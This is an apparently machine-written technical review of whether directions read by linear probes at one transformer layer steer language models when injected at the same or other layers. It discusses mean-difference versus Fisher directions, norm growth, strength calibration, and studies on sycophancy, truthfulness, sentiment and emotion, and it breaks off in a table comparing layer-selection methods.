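# Whether a direction found at one layer steers a language model when injected at other layers

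## Reading a concept at one layer and injecting it at another

A transformer language model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), passing it through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen, before producing a probability for each possible next token. At every layer, the model represents each token as a long list of numbers called an activation. In probing, researchers train simple classifiers on activations to detect a concept, such as whether a reply flatters the user. In steering, they try to change the model's behavior by adding a vector to its activations as it runs. Both methods normally use a direction in the space of activations, and people often compute a direction for one purpose and then use it for the other.

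Each direction comes from the activations of a particular layer, but it can be injected at a different one. The choice of injection layer matters because the layer where a classifier is most accurate can be far from the layer where an intervention has the most effect.

### What the layers have in common

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the layers of a transformer as communicating through one running vector per token, the residual stream. The stream begins as the token's embedding, a vector that the model looks up for that token. Each layer then computes something from the stream and adds the result back in. With $h_l$ for the stream after layer $l$, and $F_l$ for what that layer computes,

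$$h_l = h_{l-1} + F_l(h_{l-1})$$

so the stream at any depth is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Addition requires vectors with the same number of entries, which is why the stream has one width from bottom to top: 4,096 numbers at each of the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, for example. A vector computed at layer 19 will therefore fit into the stream at layer 8 or layer 30, and the software will raise no complaint.

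We can infer little about a vector's effect at another layer from the fact that it has the right number of dimensions to be added there. A direction in the residual stream has no meaning on its own. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the entire stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. A direction gets its meaning from the match between the layers that write along it and the later layers whose weights respond to it. Those weights differ from layer to layer, so layers near the output may not respond at all to a vector that the middle layers respond to strongly.

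Different layers may still represent a concept in similar ways because, as Elhage and colleagues note, information added to the stream stays there unless a later layer actively deletes it. But Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the covariance of the stream's entries differs more between layers that are further apart. They use the term representational drift for the possibility that a model represents the same feature differently at different depths.

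An older technique, the logit lens, shows the drift at work. The final step of a language model is a fixed projection, the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which turns the last layer's stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies that projection early, at layer $l$:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_l) = \text{LayerNorm}(h_l)\,W_U$$

where LayerNorm is the rescaling that the model applies to the stream before using it. The effect is to ask which tokens the model would favour if all the remaining layers added nothing. On GPT-2 the answers converge fairly steadily on the final prediction. On BLOOM and OPT 125M, two other open models, Belrose and colleagues found that for more than half the layers the top-ranked token was often just the input token again. Even where the lens works it is a rough guide. *PatchLens* (2026) gives the example of a token that ranks first at layer 10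 and that later layers then overwrite. The reverse also happens: information on which the model depends later may not show up as a top-ranked token.

### Probe layer and injection layer

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on the activations of one layer. In its most common form, logistic regression, it estimates the probability that the concept is present as

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h_l + b)$$

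where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training sets the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ so as to separate examples with the concept from examples without it. The weight vector $w$ is the probe direction.

The mean-difference direction needs no training. It is the average activation with the concept minus the average without it, at one layer:

$$v_l = \mu_l^{+} - \mu_l^{-}$$

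When examples come in matched pairs, the subtraction cancels whatever the two members of a pair share. The resulting direction can also be used to read the concept, since projecting an activation onto it gives a score. It seldom matches the probe's direction $w$, because a trained probe also adjusts for the covariance of the activations.

Steering adds a multiple of a direction $v$ to the stream:

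$$h_l' = h_l + \alpha v$$

The multiplier $\alpha$ may be negative, to steer the model away from the concept. The probe layer (also called the extraction layer in some papers) is the layer whose activations supplied the direction, and the injection layer is the layer where the experimenter adds it. Own-layer steering uses the same layer for both.

Researchers have many times both read and injected a direction for sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user over the truth. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) took multiple-choice questions with one sycophantic and one non-sycophantic answer, appended each answer letter in turn, and averaged the difference in activations at that letter to get a vector for every layer. They injected each vector at its own layer with multipliers of 1 and −1, and found the largest effects for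 their seven behaviours at layer 13 and its neighbours in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. With the sycophancy vector added at double strength, the model's reply to a proposal to eat only dessert described it as a great idea; with the vector subtracted, the reply included the objection that desserts are high in sugar and fat. But the effect was not dependable. On multiple-choice questions in the 13-billion-parameter model, adding the vector slightly lowered the average probability of the sycophantic answer, from 0.63 to 0.60.

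The experimenters in that study chose a layer only for steering. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) chose one layer for probing and one for steering in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In their examples, a professor states a belief and the assistant either endorses a false claim (sycophantic) or gives the truth (candid). Some of the candid replies agree with a professor who is right, so a probe that has only learned to detect agreement gets those wrong. They scored a mean-difference probe at each of the 32 layers and chose layer 19, where a randomly chosen sycophantic reply outscored a randomly chosen candid one 94% of the time.

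For steering, they injected each layer's own mean-difference direction and asked the model whether the assistant in a candid transcript was being sycophantic. They measured how far the injection moved the answer towards the one the model gives for a truly sycophantic transcript. The best run of five neighbouring layers was 6 to 10, so the probe layer is nine layers above the last steered layer.

The best layers for reading sycophancy and for steering it vary between studies. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026), probe accuracy on a Gemma-3 model reached 99.6% at layer 15. In *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), steering was strongest around layer 20 in each of the models tested, and the layers that raised sycophancy most tended not to be the ones that lowered it most. These studies differ in model, data and measure, so it is hard to tell why their best layers differ.

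The choice of measure alone can greatly change the apparent effect of steering. Bajwa and Poesio injected the mean-difference directions at all five layers of the block together and tested the model on held-out arithmetic questions. The model's judgment of a transcript moved the wrong way, by nearly a full gap between the two classes, yet a second language model rated the steered model's own replies 9.42 out of 10 for sycophancy, against a baseline near 1. The total size of the injection may be part of the explanation, because they had picked the block by injecting at one layer at a time, and five full-sized injections add up in the residual stream.

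### Three questions that are easy to run together

To test whether the layer where a probe reads a concept best is also the layer where injection steers it best, an experimenter gives each layer its own direction and plots the probe's accuracy and the injection's effect against depth. Bajwa and Poesio answer this question for three behaviours in one model, and *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) examines it for emotion in models that handle several kinds of input besides text.

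To test whether one fixed direction works at other layers, an experimenter holds the direction constant and changes only the injection layer, as Panickssery and colleagues did with their layer-13 vectors. A direction used this way, unchanged except perhaps in size, is called a copied direction. The natural comparison is with a direction found at the receiving layer itself.

Testing whether a change made at one layer survives to later layers requires a single injection and measurements at those layers. The measurements show whether the added component is still there, has grown or shrunk, or has turned into something else.

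Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Bajwa and Poesio computed a new direction at every layer, so the gap they found for sycophancy between layer 19 and layers 6 to 10 concerns own-layer steering. It does not show whether the layer-19 direction would do anything at layer 8. Even if a push survives through later layers, copying the direction to them may not work. A push at layer 10 may have large effects at layer 20, but the layers between may have changed its form, and the remaining layers may hardly respond to the original vector added directly at layer 20. A copied direction could also work well at both layers even if the layers between erase most of what is added at the first.

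### How hard to push

All three questions involve comparing injections at different depths, and the size of the injections alone can make the comparison misleading. If the multiplier is too small, the injection has no effect, and if it is too large, the text becomes incoherent. On the same arithmetic questions, the judge in Bajwa and Poesio's experiment scored coherence at 9.21 out of 10 for an injection of half a class gap, 4.17 for a full gap and 1.00 for two gaps. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) describes the usual way of choosing the multiplier as ad hoc tuning.

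A vector of fixed size usually makes up a smaller share of the residual stream at later layers, because the stream grows with depth. Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, measured the stream's norm (its length as a vector) in a range of models. In GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers, the norm rose by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, or roughly fivefold in total. LayerNorm rescales the stream to a standard size before each layer processes it, so the effect of an added vector depends on its size relative to the stream. A vector with a tenth of the stream's norm at layer 5 would have only about a fiftieth of it at layer 41.

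Such growth is common but not universal. Heimersheim and Turner saw the norm fall at some depths in several EleutherAI models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an architecture that prevents the growth by dividing the stream by the square root of the number of outputs added so far. This keeps the norm roughly constant if those outputs are equally large and unrelated.

Steering a layer with its own raw mean difference partly corrects for the growth of the residual stream, since the difference between two large averages tends to be large. Panickssery and colleagues kept the raw sizes across layers for this reason, but acknowledged that a constant multiplier could still have skewed their choice of the best layer. A vector copied from another layer lacks this correction. In a model whose stream grows with depth, a vector from the middle layers is too large relative to the stream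 when injected early and too small when injected late, so its effect would tend to fall with depth even if the direction meant the same thing at every layer.

The simplest remedy is to set the push as a fraction of the activation's own norm,

$$h_l' = h_l + \alpha\,\lVert h_l\rVert\,\hat v$$

where $\hat v$ is the direction scaled to length one. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) does this token by token, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, uses ordinary multipliers but reports each push alongside its ratio to the average norm at the injection layer.

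The norm, however, measures the activation across all its dimensions, and the concept occupies only one of them. If the activations varied equally in all 4,096 dimensions around zero, the standard deviation along any single direction would be 1/64 of the norm. A push of a tenth of the norm would then move the activation more than six standard deviations along the concept's direction, far outside what the later layers normally receive. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, therefore scale by the spread, multiplying $\hat v$ by the standard deviation of the activations projected onto it. Bajwa and Poesio use a similar unit, the gap between the two class averages.

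Both methods fix the size of the push where it enters. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, fix its consequences at the output instead. They run the model on neutral prompts, with and without the injection, and measure how far the next-token probabilities move, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. They then adjust the multiplier $c$ on a unit-length vector $v$ until the divergence $\kappa$ lies between 0.09 and 0.11. For small pushes

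$$\kappa \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,c^2\, v^{\top} F v$$

where the matrix $F$ (the Fisher information) records how sensitive the output is to a push in each direction. Two vectors of equal length can have very different values of $v^{\top}Fv$, so they can disturb the model by very different amounts. For comparing layers this is probably the fairest of the methods, because it allows for whatever the intervening layers do to the disturbance. It is also the most laborious, requiring a separate search for each direction and each layer, and the match holds only for the neutral prompts and the length of text (16 tokens in this case) on which the search ran.

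Even a well-matched injection might change a model's output simply because it disturbs the activations, whatever its direction. The random-direction control tests for this by repeating the injection with a random vector of equal size. In a steering experiment on an OLMo model in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), the random vector alone lowered the target outcome by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and by 7.8 at double that strength. The probe's direction still moved the outcome by 18 to 34 points relative to the random vector, depending on sign and strength, but a comparison with only the unsteered model would have misstated the effect. A single random vector is a weak baseline, and its effect probably changes with depth. Kocielnik and colleagues draw eight random vectors per model, inject them at the same layers and strengths as the real directions, and count an effect only if it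 lies more than 3.5 standard deviations from the random average.

Comparing a direction with random vectors can show that its effect is larger than that of a generic disturbance, but little more. In a space of thousands of dimensions, random vectors are almost perpendicular to any direction of interest, as Luo and colleagues confirmed for 320 of them at layer 28 of Qwen3-14B. Their direction against sycophancy had a larger effect than any of the 320. That result doesn't show whether the direction represents truthfulness or contradicting the user, because a random vector has almost no component along either.

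## Why a good probe direction can be a poor steering direction

A probe direction that separates examples well can steer poorly even at the layer where it was found. If a direction from layer 19 has no effect when injected at layer 8, the change of layer may not be the cause, because the direction might have had no effect at layer 19 either. It therefore helps to compare directions at a fixed layer before varying the layer.

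### Why a probe tilts away from the mean difference

The mean difference at a layer, $\Delta\mu$, depends only on the averages of the two classes. A probe also has to cope with how widely the examples scatter around those averages. The within-class covariance matrix $\Sigma_W$ records this scatter: how much each coordinate varies among examples of the same class, and which coordinates vary together. The direction with the most variance between the classes relative to the variance within them is the Fisher discriminant:

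$$w_{\text{Fisher}} \propto \Sigma_W^{-1}\,\Delta\mu$$

A common score for a probe is the AUROC, the probability that a random example with the concept scores higher than a random example without it (0.5 is chance). If both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, the Fisher discriminant has the highest AUROC of any direction, and logistic regression with unlimited data would find the same direction.

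Suppose activations had only two coordinates. The classes differ by one unit in the first coordinate and not at all in the second, so $\Delta\mu = (1, 0)$. Within each class both coordinates have variance 1, and their covariance is 0.9, so when one is unusually high the other usually is as well. Then

$$\Sigma_W^{-1}\Delta\mu = \frac{1}{0.19}\begin{pmatrix}1\\-0.9\end{pmatrix}$$

The second coordinate carries no information about the concept by itself, but it is strongly correlated with the noise in the first, so subtracting it cancels most of that noise. Along the discriminant, scaled to length one, the class averages are 0.74 apart, compared with 1 along the mean difference, but the standard deviation within each class falls from 1 to 0.32. As a result, the AUROC rises from 0.76 to about 0.95.

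The tilt makes the discriminant worse for steering. Its cosine with the mean difference is 0.74, so a unit step along the discriminant moves the first coordinate by 0.74 and the second by −0.67. If the later layers respond to the first coordinate, the step loses about a quarter of the intended push and makes a large change in a coordinate unrelated to the concept. A unit step along the mean difference instead moves the average activation without the concept exactly onto the average with it.

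A probe maps an activation to a number, while a steering vector displaces the activation. They are easy to confuse because both are lists of the same length. If we measured one coordinate in units ten times smaller, the number for any displacement along it would be ten times larger, but a probe's weight on it would have to be ten times smaller to give the same score. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) makes this point formally. A probe vector belongs to the dual space, the space of linear functions on activations, so the usual practice of adding it to an activation mixes two kinds of object. Multiplying the discriminant by the covariance undoes the tilt. In the example, $\Sigma_W(1, -0.9)^{\top} = (0.19, 0)^{\top}$, which points along the mean difference again.

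None of this guarantees that the mean difference steers well. Both directions are computed from the statistics of one layer's activations, without using the weights of the layers that process the injected vector, so which one steers better has to be tested.

### From the probe to the mean difference by degrees

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, looked for the best direction between the two ends. They used LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, mainly at a layer a little under halfway up. An activation has thousands of coordinates and they had fewer examples than that, so the estimated covariance matrix has no inverse. They therefore added a constant $\lambda$ to its diagonal:

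$$w_\lambda = \frac{(\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu}{\lVert(\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu\rVert}$$

When $\lambda$ is very large, it dominates the covariance, and $w_\lambda$ approaches the direction of the mean difference. As $\lambda$ shrinks, $w_\lambda$ moves towards the discriminant. $\lambda$ is expressed in multiples of $\tau$, the average within-class variance per coordinate. In the two-coordinate example, $\tau$ is 1, and setting $\lambda = \tau$ gives a direction proportional to $(2, -0.9)$, which has a cosine of 0.91 with the mean difference and an AUROC of 0.87.

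For truthfulness, they probed true and false answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and measured how much steering raised the log-likelihood of the correct answer relative to the most likely wrong one. For sentiment, they used Yelp reviews and measured the odds that the next word would be one like "great" rather than one like "terrible". They compared all directions at the same level of side effect, measured as the average KL divergence on 200 neutral sentences, much as SteerCheck does.

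In all six combinations of model and concept, probing worked best at or near $\lambda = \tau$, with an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.98. Steering worked best at $\lambda$ between $10\tau$ and $316\tau$, closer to the mean difference. The mean difference was a much weaker probe, with an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.89. In Gemma it barely detected either concept (0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment) but still steered both.

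How badly a good probe steers is less consistent. In the main runs, the texts used for probing differed from the prompts used for steering. For sentiment, the probing texts were up to 120 words of a review, while the steering prompt contained the first 24 words and a closing phrase. Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison with matched texts. The table gives the steering effect at $\lambda = \tau$, which is close to the best probe, as a fraction of the mean difference's effect.

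| Concept | Model | Main runs | Matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | LLaMA | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.64 | 1.30 |
| Sentiment | LLaMA | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.79 | 0.34 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 1.00 | 0.54 |

With matched texts, the direction near the best probe loses most of its steering effect for sentiment in two of the models and about half in the third. The exception is truthfulness in Gemma, where matching the texts meant dropping an instruction from the steering prompt. This cut the mean difference's effect from 0.56 to 0.19, so the ratio of 1.30 compares two weak effects. Even there, the best steering direction was closer to the mean difference than the best probe was.

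The geometry of the two-coordinate example explains much of the pattern. Sadeghi and Becker predicted each direction's effect by multiplying its cosine with the mean difference by the largest push the side-effect limit allowed. Across the 14 directions, the predictions correlated with the measured effects at 0.91 or higher in every case. Towards the probe end, the cosine was only 0.25 to 0.46, and the limit allowed a push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard as along the mean difference, which was too little to make up for the lower cosine. The predictions were too low for sentiment in LLaMA and Qwen, where some of the push at right angles to the mean difference evidently also steered the model.

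It is also uncertain exactly which direction steers best. For sentiment, an intermediate direction beat the mean difference by 27–56% in the main runs. With matched texts, this advantage disappeared in LLaMA and Gemma and fell from 56% to 31% in Qwen. For truthfulness, no direction clearly beat the mean difference in the main runs, but an intermediate direction clearly beat it in LLaMA and Qwen when the experimenters rotated the activation towards the direction instead of adding the direction to the activation.

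A sweep over ten depths, from an eighth to seven-eighths of the way up each model, shows that the separation between the best probing and steering directions does not depend on the choice of layer. Sadeghi and Becker recomputed six directions at each depth and used the same layer for probing and steering. The steering optimum lay closer to the mean difference than the probing optimum did in 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of LLaMA, where the mean difference did not steer. They treated directions within one standard error of the best as tied, and in 55 of the 59 combinations the tied ranges for probing and steering did not overlap. The sweep covers only three models and two concepts, so these results amount to far fewer than 59 independent confirmations.

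In the sweep, how well a probe direction steered compared with the mean difference also depended on the concept. For truthfulness, the best probe had 16–70% of the mean difference's steering effect between layers 8 and 20 in LLaMA and between layers 8 and 18 in Qwen. For sentiment, it had 71–172% across all layers and models, though this comparison used unmatched texts. The third concept was whether the model could reach a correct answer to a factual question, and steering aimed to make the model say that it did not know. In LLaMA, the probe direction turned 32% of uncertain errors into abstentions, compared with 44% for the mean difference, but the two did about equally well in Qwen and Gemma.

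These directions come from a formula, but most researchers train their probes. With fewer examples than dimensions, a lightly regularised logistic probe tends towards the direction with the widest margin between the two classes, which may not belong to this family. With so few examples, the smallest values of $\lambda$ give the part of the mean difference that lies outside the within-class variation in the sample, which is not quite the Fisher discriminant.

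The tilt cannot explain every gap between reading and steering. Bajwa and Poesio used the mean difference for both, so the distance they found between the best layers for reading sycophancy and the best layers for steering it must have another cause.

### Trained probes

The largest comparison for trained probes is *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, early 2025), which tested 500 concepts at two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Each probe was trained on 144 examples, and its weight vector was used both to detect the concept and to steer at the same layer. A language model rated the steered replies from 0 to 2 on whether they contained the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, which is low if any one of them is low.

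Averaged over the four layers, the trained probe and the mean difference detected concepts about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.940 and 0.942. But the mean difference scored 0.239 for steering and the probe only 0.098. Both steering scores were far below the 0.894 achieved by prompting the model.

The tie in detection differs from Sadeghi and Becker's results, where the mean difference was clearly the worse probe. AxBench's detection task may have been easier, since the examples with the concept came from a different language model than most of those without it, and a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914. A probe's accuracy did not indicate how badly it would steer.

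A single direction can be better at both detection and steering if it is trained for both. Wu and colleagues also trained a direction to detect the concept and, when added to the activations, to make text containing the concept more likely. It scored 0.938 for detection and 0.543 for steering. Ordinary probes therefore steer poorly at least partly because their classification loss doesn't reward a direction for changing the output.

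### Directions with no effect, or too broad an effect

Some reports from 2026 describe directions that probes read accurately but that have almost no effect when added to the model's activations. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) trained logistic probes on six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight training stages. Every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.990. Xun added each probe's direction at the layer where the probe had read it and compared the change in the model's answer with the change from random directions of the same size. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training stage, including all six fully trained models, the effect was within two standard deviations of the average for random directions. In four of the other five, the effect was harmful, and all four occurred within the first 2,000 training steps.

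For the two largest models, the experiment's noise exceeded the largest average effect it found anywhere, so it might have missed a small effect. A second experiment, on OLMo-2 models, supported the same conclusion, but Xun considers this support weak because the experiment covered only two model sizes. Xun did not test a mean-difference direction, so we cannot tell whether the probe's direction was at fault or whether no simple direction would have worked at those layers.

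The mean difference can fail as well. According to *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), steering with an added direction $d$ depends on the direction's own projection onto the vocabulary:

$$C(h + d) \approx C(h) + C(d)$$

where $C$ is the logit lens. If $C(d)$ favours the target words, steering works. If it favours unrelated words, the effect is unpredictable. Among the 24 families of concepts in that paper were some that the model represented, but whose mean difference did not line up with the target words, and steering had no effect on them. The approximation ignores everything that the layers above the injection compute, so it should be least reliable for injections early in the model.

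Some steering failures may occur because the model represents the concept but does not use it, a possibility that *Representation Without Control* (2026) calls epiphenomenal. This does not seem to explain every case. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a probe could detect language models' failures on medical tasks, but adding a fixed direction did not correct them. Erasing the information the probe could read lowered performance by 3.6 percentage points, more than a generic disturbance would explain, so the model was apparently using something in that direction. Removing a component that a computation needs can hurt performance even if adding more of it does not help.

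Other directions have a strong effect that is too broad. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, took the average layer 8 activation of Llama-3-8B-Instruct before it disagreed with a user, subtracted the average before it agreed, and injected the difference at the same layer. Agreement fell by 89% on topics where the model had agreed with whichever side the user took. The injection also reduced agreement with plain facts, such as that the Earth is round, by 14%. With a neutral prompt and half the injection strength, agreement with plain facts fell from 100% to 70%.

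Buchan found that activations for the two kinds of agreement varied along largely different sets of directions, which overlapped much less than those from random splits of the same data. The steering direction nevertheless had nearly equal components in both sets. It was a mean difference, the better end of Sadeghi and Becker's family of directions, so choosing that end does not protect against side effects. The examples probably explain much of the result, though, because a direction computed from agreement minus disagreement should encode agreement, and nothing in that calculation singles out the sycophantic kind.

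Concepts that can be read but not steered may nonetheless be unusual. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) examined 72 pairings of a model with a simple task, such as giving the first letter of a word. It used the logit lens for reading and function vectors, which researchers extract from prompts that demonstrate a task, for steering. Both reading and steering worked in 54 pairings. Only 2 were readable but not steerable, while 14 were steerable but not readable. A trained probe can pick up information that the logit lens misses, so the counts might be quite different with probes.

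### Would a stronger push close the gap?

A larger multiplier can give the probe direction the same effect as the mean difference, but it also increases the disturbance to other coordinates. In the two-coordinate example, a step of 1.35 along the discriminant moves the first coordinate by a full unit, just as a unit step along the mean difference does. It also moves the second coordinate by −0.9, whereas the mean difference leaves that coordinate unchanged.

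Experiments on vision-language models show a similar problem. In *Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026), a linear probe trained on 256 examples needed about twice the steering strength of the paper's own method to change attributes of an object in an image. At strengths where each method succeeded 40% of the time, a trained probe changed the object's name, which should have stayed the same, four times as often as the paper's method did.

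Sadeghi and Becker's comparison accounts for strength by giving each direction the largest push the side-effect limit allows. They also tried limits from a quarter to four times the original. At every limit, the best steering direction in all six main combinations was at $\lambda = 3\tau$ or higher, and the direction at $\lambda = \tau$ had only 13–27% of the mean difference's effect on truthfulness in LLaMA and Qwen. But the side effect grows roughly with the square of the push, so this sixteenfold range of limits covers only about a fourfold range of strengths.

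Wu and colleagues searched more widely, trying 14 strengths for every concept and method. They chose the best strength on half of the instructions and scored it on the other half. The probe's steering score of 0.098 was measured after this search. The search included very strong injections, but the overall score penalises replies that are incoherent or ignore the instruction.

When a direction has no measurable effect, it is harder to rule out that the edit was too weak. Xun reports flat responses at every strength tested, but acknowledges that steering large models effectively may need much larger edits, which would have side effects. In Buchan's experiment, a stronger edit worked but did not make the direction selective. Doubling the multiplier from 1 to 2 cut sycophantic agreement from 33% to 9% and lowered agreement with facts from 78% to 72%. At a multiplier of 4, fewer than 68% of replies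 were valid answers.

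## Whether the layer that reads best is the layer that steers best

Own-layer steering injects each direction at the layer where it was found, so the comparison is between how probe accuracy and steering effect vary with depth. Measuring the steering effect takes more compute because it requires many steered runs at every layer, so researchers often just inject at the layer where probe accuracy peaks. This works if steering peaks at a nearby layer, or if the steering effect varies so little with depth that missing its peak weakens the effect only slightly.

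### Emotion in three models

*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* tests the shortcut in three models that accept sound and images as well as text. The researchers gathered 375 samples, 25 for each of five emotions in each of the three media. At every layer, they took the mean difference between an emotion's samples and neutral samples, removed the two directions along which the whole dataset varied most, and injected the result at 12% of the activation's norm. A separate classifier then scored the emotion in the model's output text. Because they steered with mean differences, a tilt in a probe's direction cannot explain a gap between the reading and steering curves.

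The table gives the peak of each curve and its depth, as a fraction from 0 at the first layer to 1 at the last.

| Model | Layers | Probe peak | Steering peak | Correlation between curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 28 | 27 (1.00) | 20 (0.74) | 0.45 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 32 | 25 (0.81) | 15 (0.48) | 0.55 |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | 36 | 10 (0.29) | 19 (0.54) | 0.36 |

The paper concludes that the best layer for steering is in the same middle-to-late band across architectures, while the best layer for reading can be almost anywhere. The evidence for this is weaker than the table suggests.

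The experimenters had registered in advance that they would count the curves as separate if the correlation between them was below 0.30 or their peaks were at least five layers apart. All three correlations were above 0.30, so the result depends on the distance between peaks, and the position of a peak means little where the curve is nearly flat. In Qwen, the probe had already reached 95% of its best accuracy by layer 20, the steering peak, so the first layer where the probe came close to its best would have been a good choice for injection. The steering peak also varied with injection strength and emotion. It was at layer 18 when the injection was 8% of the norm, and at the full 12% the three emotions tested peaked at layers 17 (anger), 18 (joy) and 20 (sadness).

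The probe curve is also a narrow measure of how readable emotion is, because the experimenters trained probes on audio or on images, tested them on text, and averaged the two accuracies. Its peak at layer 27 therefore shows where emotion in text looks most like emotion in speech and pictures. Probes trained and tested on text might be most accurate at a different layer.

The paper reports that injecting at layers 10, 14, 18 and 22 of Qwen together raised the classifier's probability of joy by 0.549, about 26 times the 0.021 increase from injecting at layer 27 alone. But this comparison changes the number of injections as well as their position. Injecting at layer 18 alone gave an increase of 0.152, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.004 to 0.313, which overlaps the interval for layer 27 (−0.078 to 0.128). Moving a single injection from layer 27 to layer 18 therefore accounts for 0.131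 of the 0.528 difference. The ratio is also unstable because the effect at layer 27 was indistinguishable from zero, and a random vector injected there gave 0.019.

A sweep over all 28 layers gives better evidence, with 100 steered texts per setting instead of 30. The joy effect was 0.194 at layer 18 and close to zero from layer 25 onwards, so the probe's peak, layer 27, was a bad place to inject in this model. It was also an extreme choice, because it is the last layer and only the final rescaling and the unembedding act on anything added there.

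Even the effect in the middle layers depends on which model scores it. When GPT-5.5 scored the texts from 150 prompts, the four-layer injection raised joy by 0.246, less than half the classifier's figure for the original 30 prompts. Sadness and anger rose by only about 0.02 each.

Injecting at two layers sometimes did more than the two single injections added together. This happened in 8 of the 12 pairs tested for joy and 7 of the 12 for anger, and the strongest pairs combined two of layers 14, 18 and 22. For sadness, half of the pairs did worse than the best single layer. The experimenters treat these results as independent support for a steering zone in the middle-to-late layers. But two injections also push harder in total than one. If the joy score hardly moves until the push passes some threshold, doubling the injection at layer 18 might do just as well.

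The claim about architecture depends heavily on MiniCPM, which barely responded to steering. Injecting at layers 14, 18, 22 and 27 together changed its joy score by only 0.022, with an interval from −0.064 to 0.122, even though layer 18 is next to the supposed peak. The highest point of such a weak curve may well be noise, and two layers picked at random from 36 would be at least five apart about three times in four. Without MiniCPM, the contrast reverses, since the other two models' probe peaks are 0.19 of full depth apart and their steering peaks are 0.26 apart. Even with all three models, three depths picked at random would fall in a band as narrow as the steering band about one time in six.

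The paper also proposes a formula for where steering should work. A layer needs to represent the concept already, and enough layers have to remain for the injection to influence:

$$\text{steer}(l) \propto \max(0,\ \text{probe}(l) - \theta)\times\max(0,\ l_{\max} - l - \tau)$$

Here $\text{probe}(l)$ is the probe's accuracy at layer $l$, $l_{\max}$ is the last layer, and $\theta$ and $\tau$ are thresholds that the experimenters fitted separately to each model. The formula gave layer 20 for Qwen, which was correct, and layer 16 for Phi-4, which was one layer too late. These results are weak evidence for the formula because it has two adjustable thresholds for each peak it predicts. For MiniCPM it gave layer 10, which was nine layers too early. No choice of thresholds could have corrected this error, because both factors are lower after the probe's peak than at it, so the formula can never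 put the steering peak after the probe peak.

The reasoning behind the formula may still be partly right. In Qwen, the word for the target emotion typically entered the logit lens's top 50 tokens at layer 23, a few layers after the steering peak. The paper's explanation is that steering works best once the model has formed a stable representation but before it has committed to particular words.

### Steering towards a particular word

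*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* recommends injecting before the model has settled on its words. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* finds almost the reverse for factual answers, which could be steered only once the logit lens could read them. It proposes a diagnostic called the Linear Accessibility Profile, whose main component is the logit lens's accuracy at each layer:

$$A_{\text{lin}}(l) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\arg\max \text{LogitLens}\big(h_l^{(i)}\big) = t_i\right]$$

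This is the share of $N$ prompts for which the lens ranks the correct next token $t_i$ first. It needs no training, and the paper estimates that it takes about a thirtieth of the compute needed to try an injection at every layer of a 32-layer model.

The main experiment used Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, and five families of prompts: arithmetic, geography, sequences such as the months of the year, word transformations and analogies. In each family, the experimenter picked one answer as the target, for example "November" for sequences. The steering direction at each layer was the mean difference in activations between prompts with that answer and the others. The experimenter then injected this direction into the other prompts and measured how much the target's probability rose.

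Lens accuracy was zero up to layer 15 in all five families and rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. The steering effect followed a similar pattern. At layer 13, the middle of the model, the injection raised the target's probability by 0.006 for arithmetic and not at all for the other four families. Across layers, the rank correlation between lens accuracy and steering effect ranged from 0.72 to 0.87. Some of that correlation arises simply because both increase with depth. After adjusting for layer number, the pooled correlation was 0.51, and for geography alone it was no longer statistically significant.

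The paper then compares ways of choosing the injection layer. The table shows how much the target's probability rose with injection at the layer each method picked.

| Family | Trying every layer | Logit lens | Always layer 24 | Trained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.004 |
| Word transformation | 0.244 | 0.243 | 0.243 | – |
| Analogy | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.149 | – |
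| Arithmetic | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.120 | 0.113 |
| Geography | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.066 | 0.034 |

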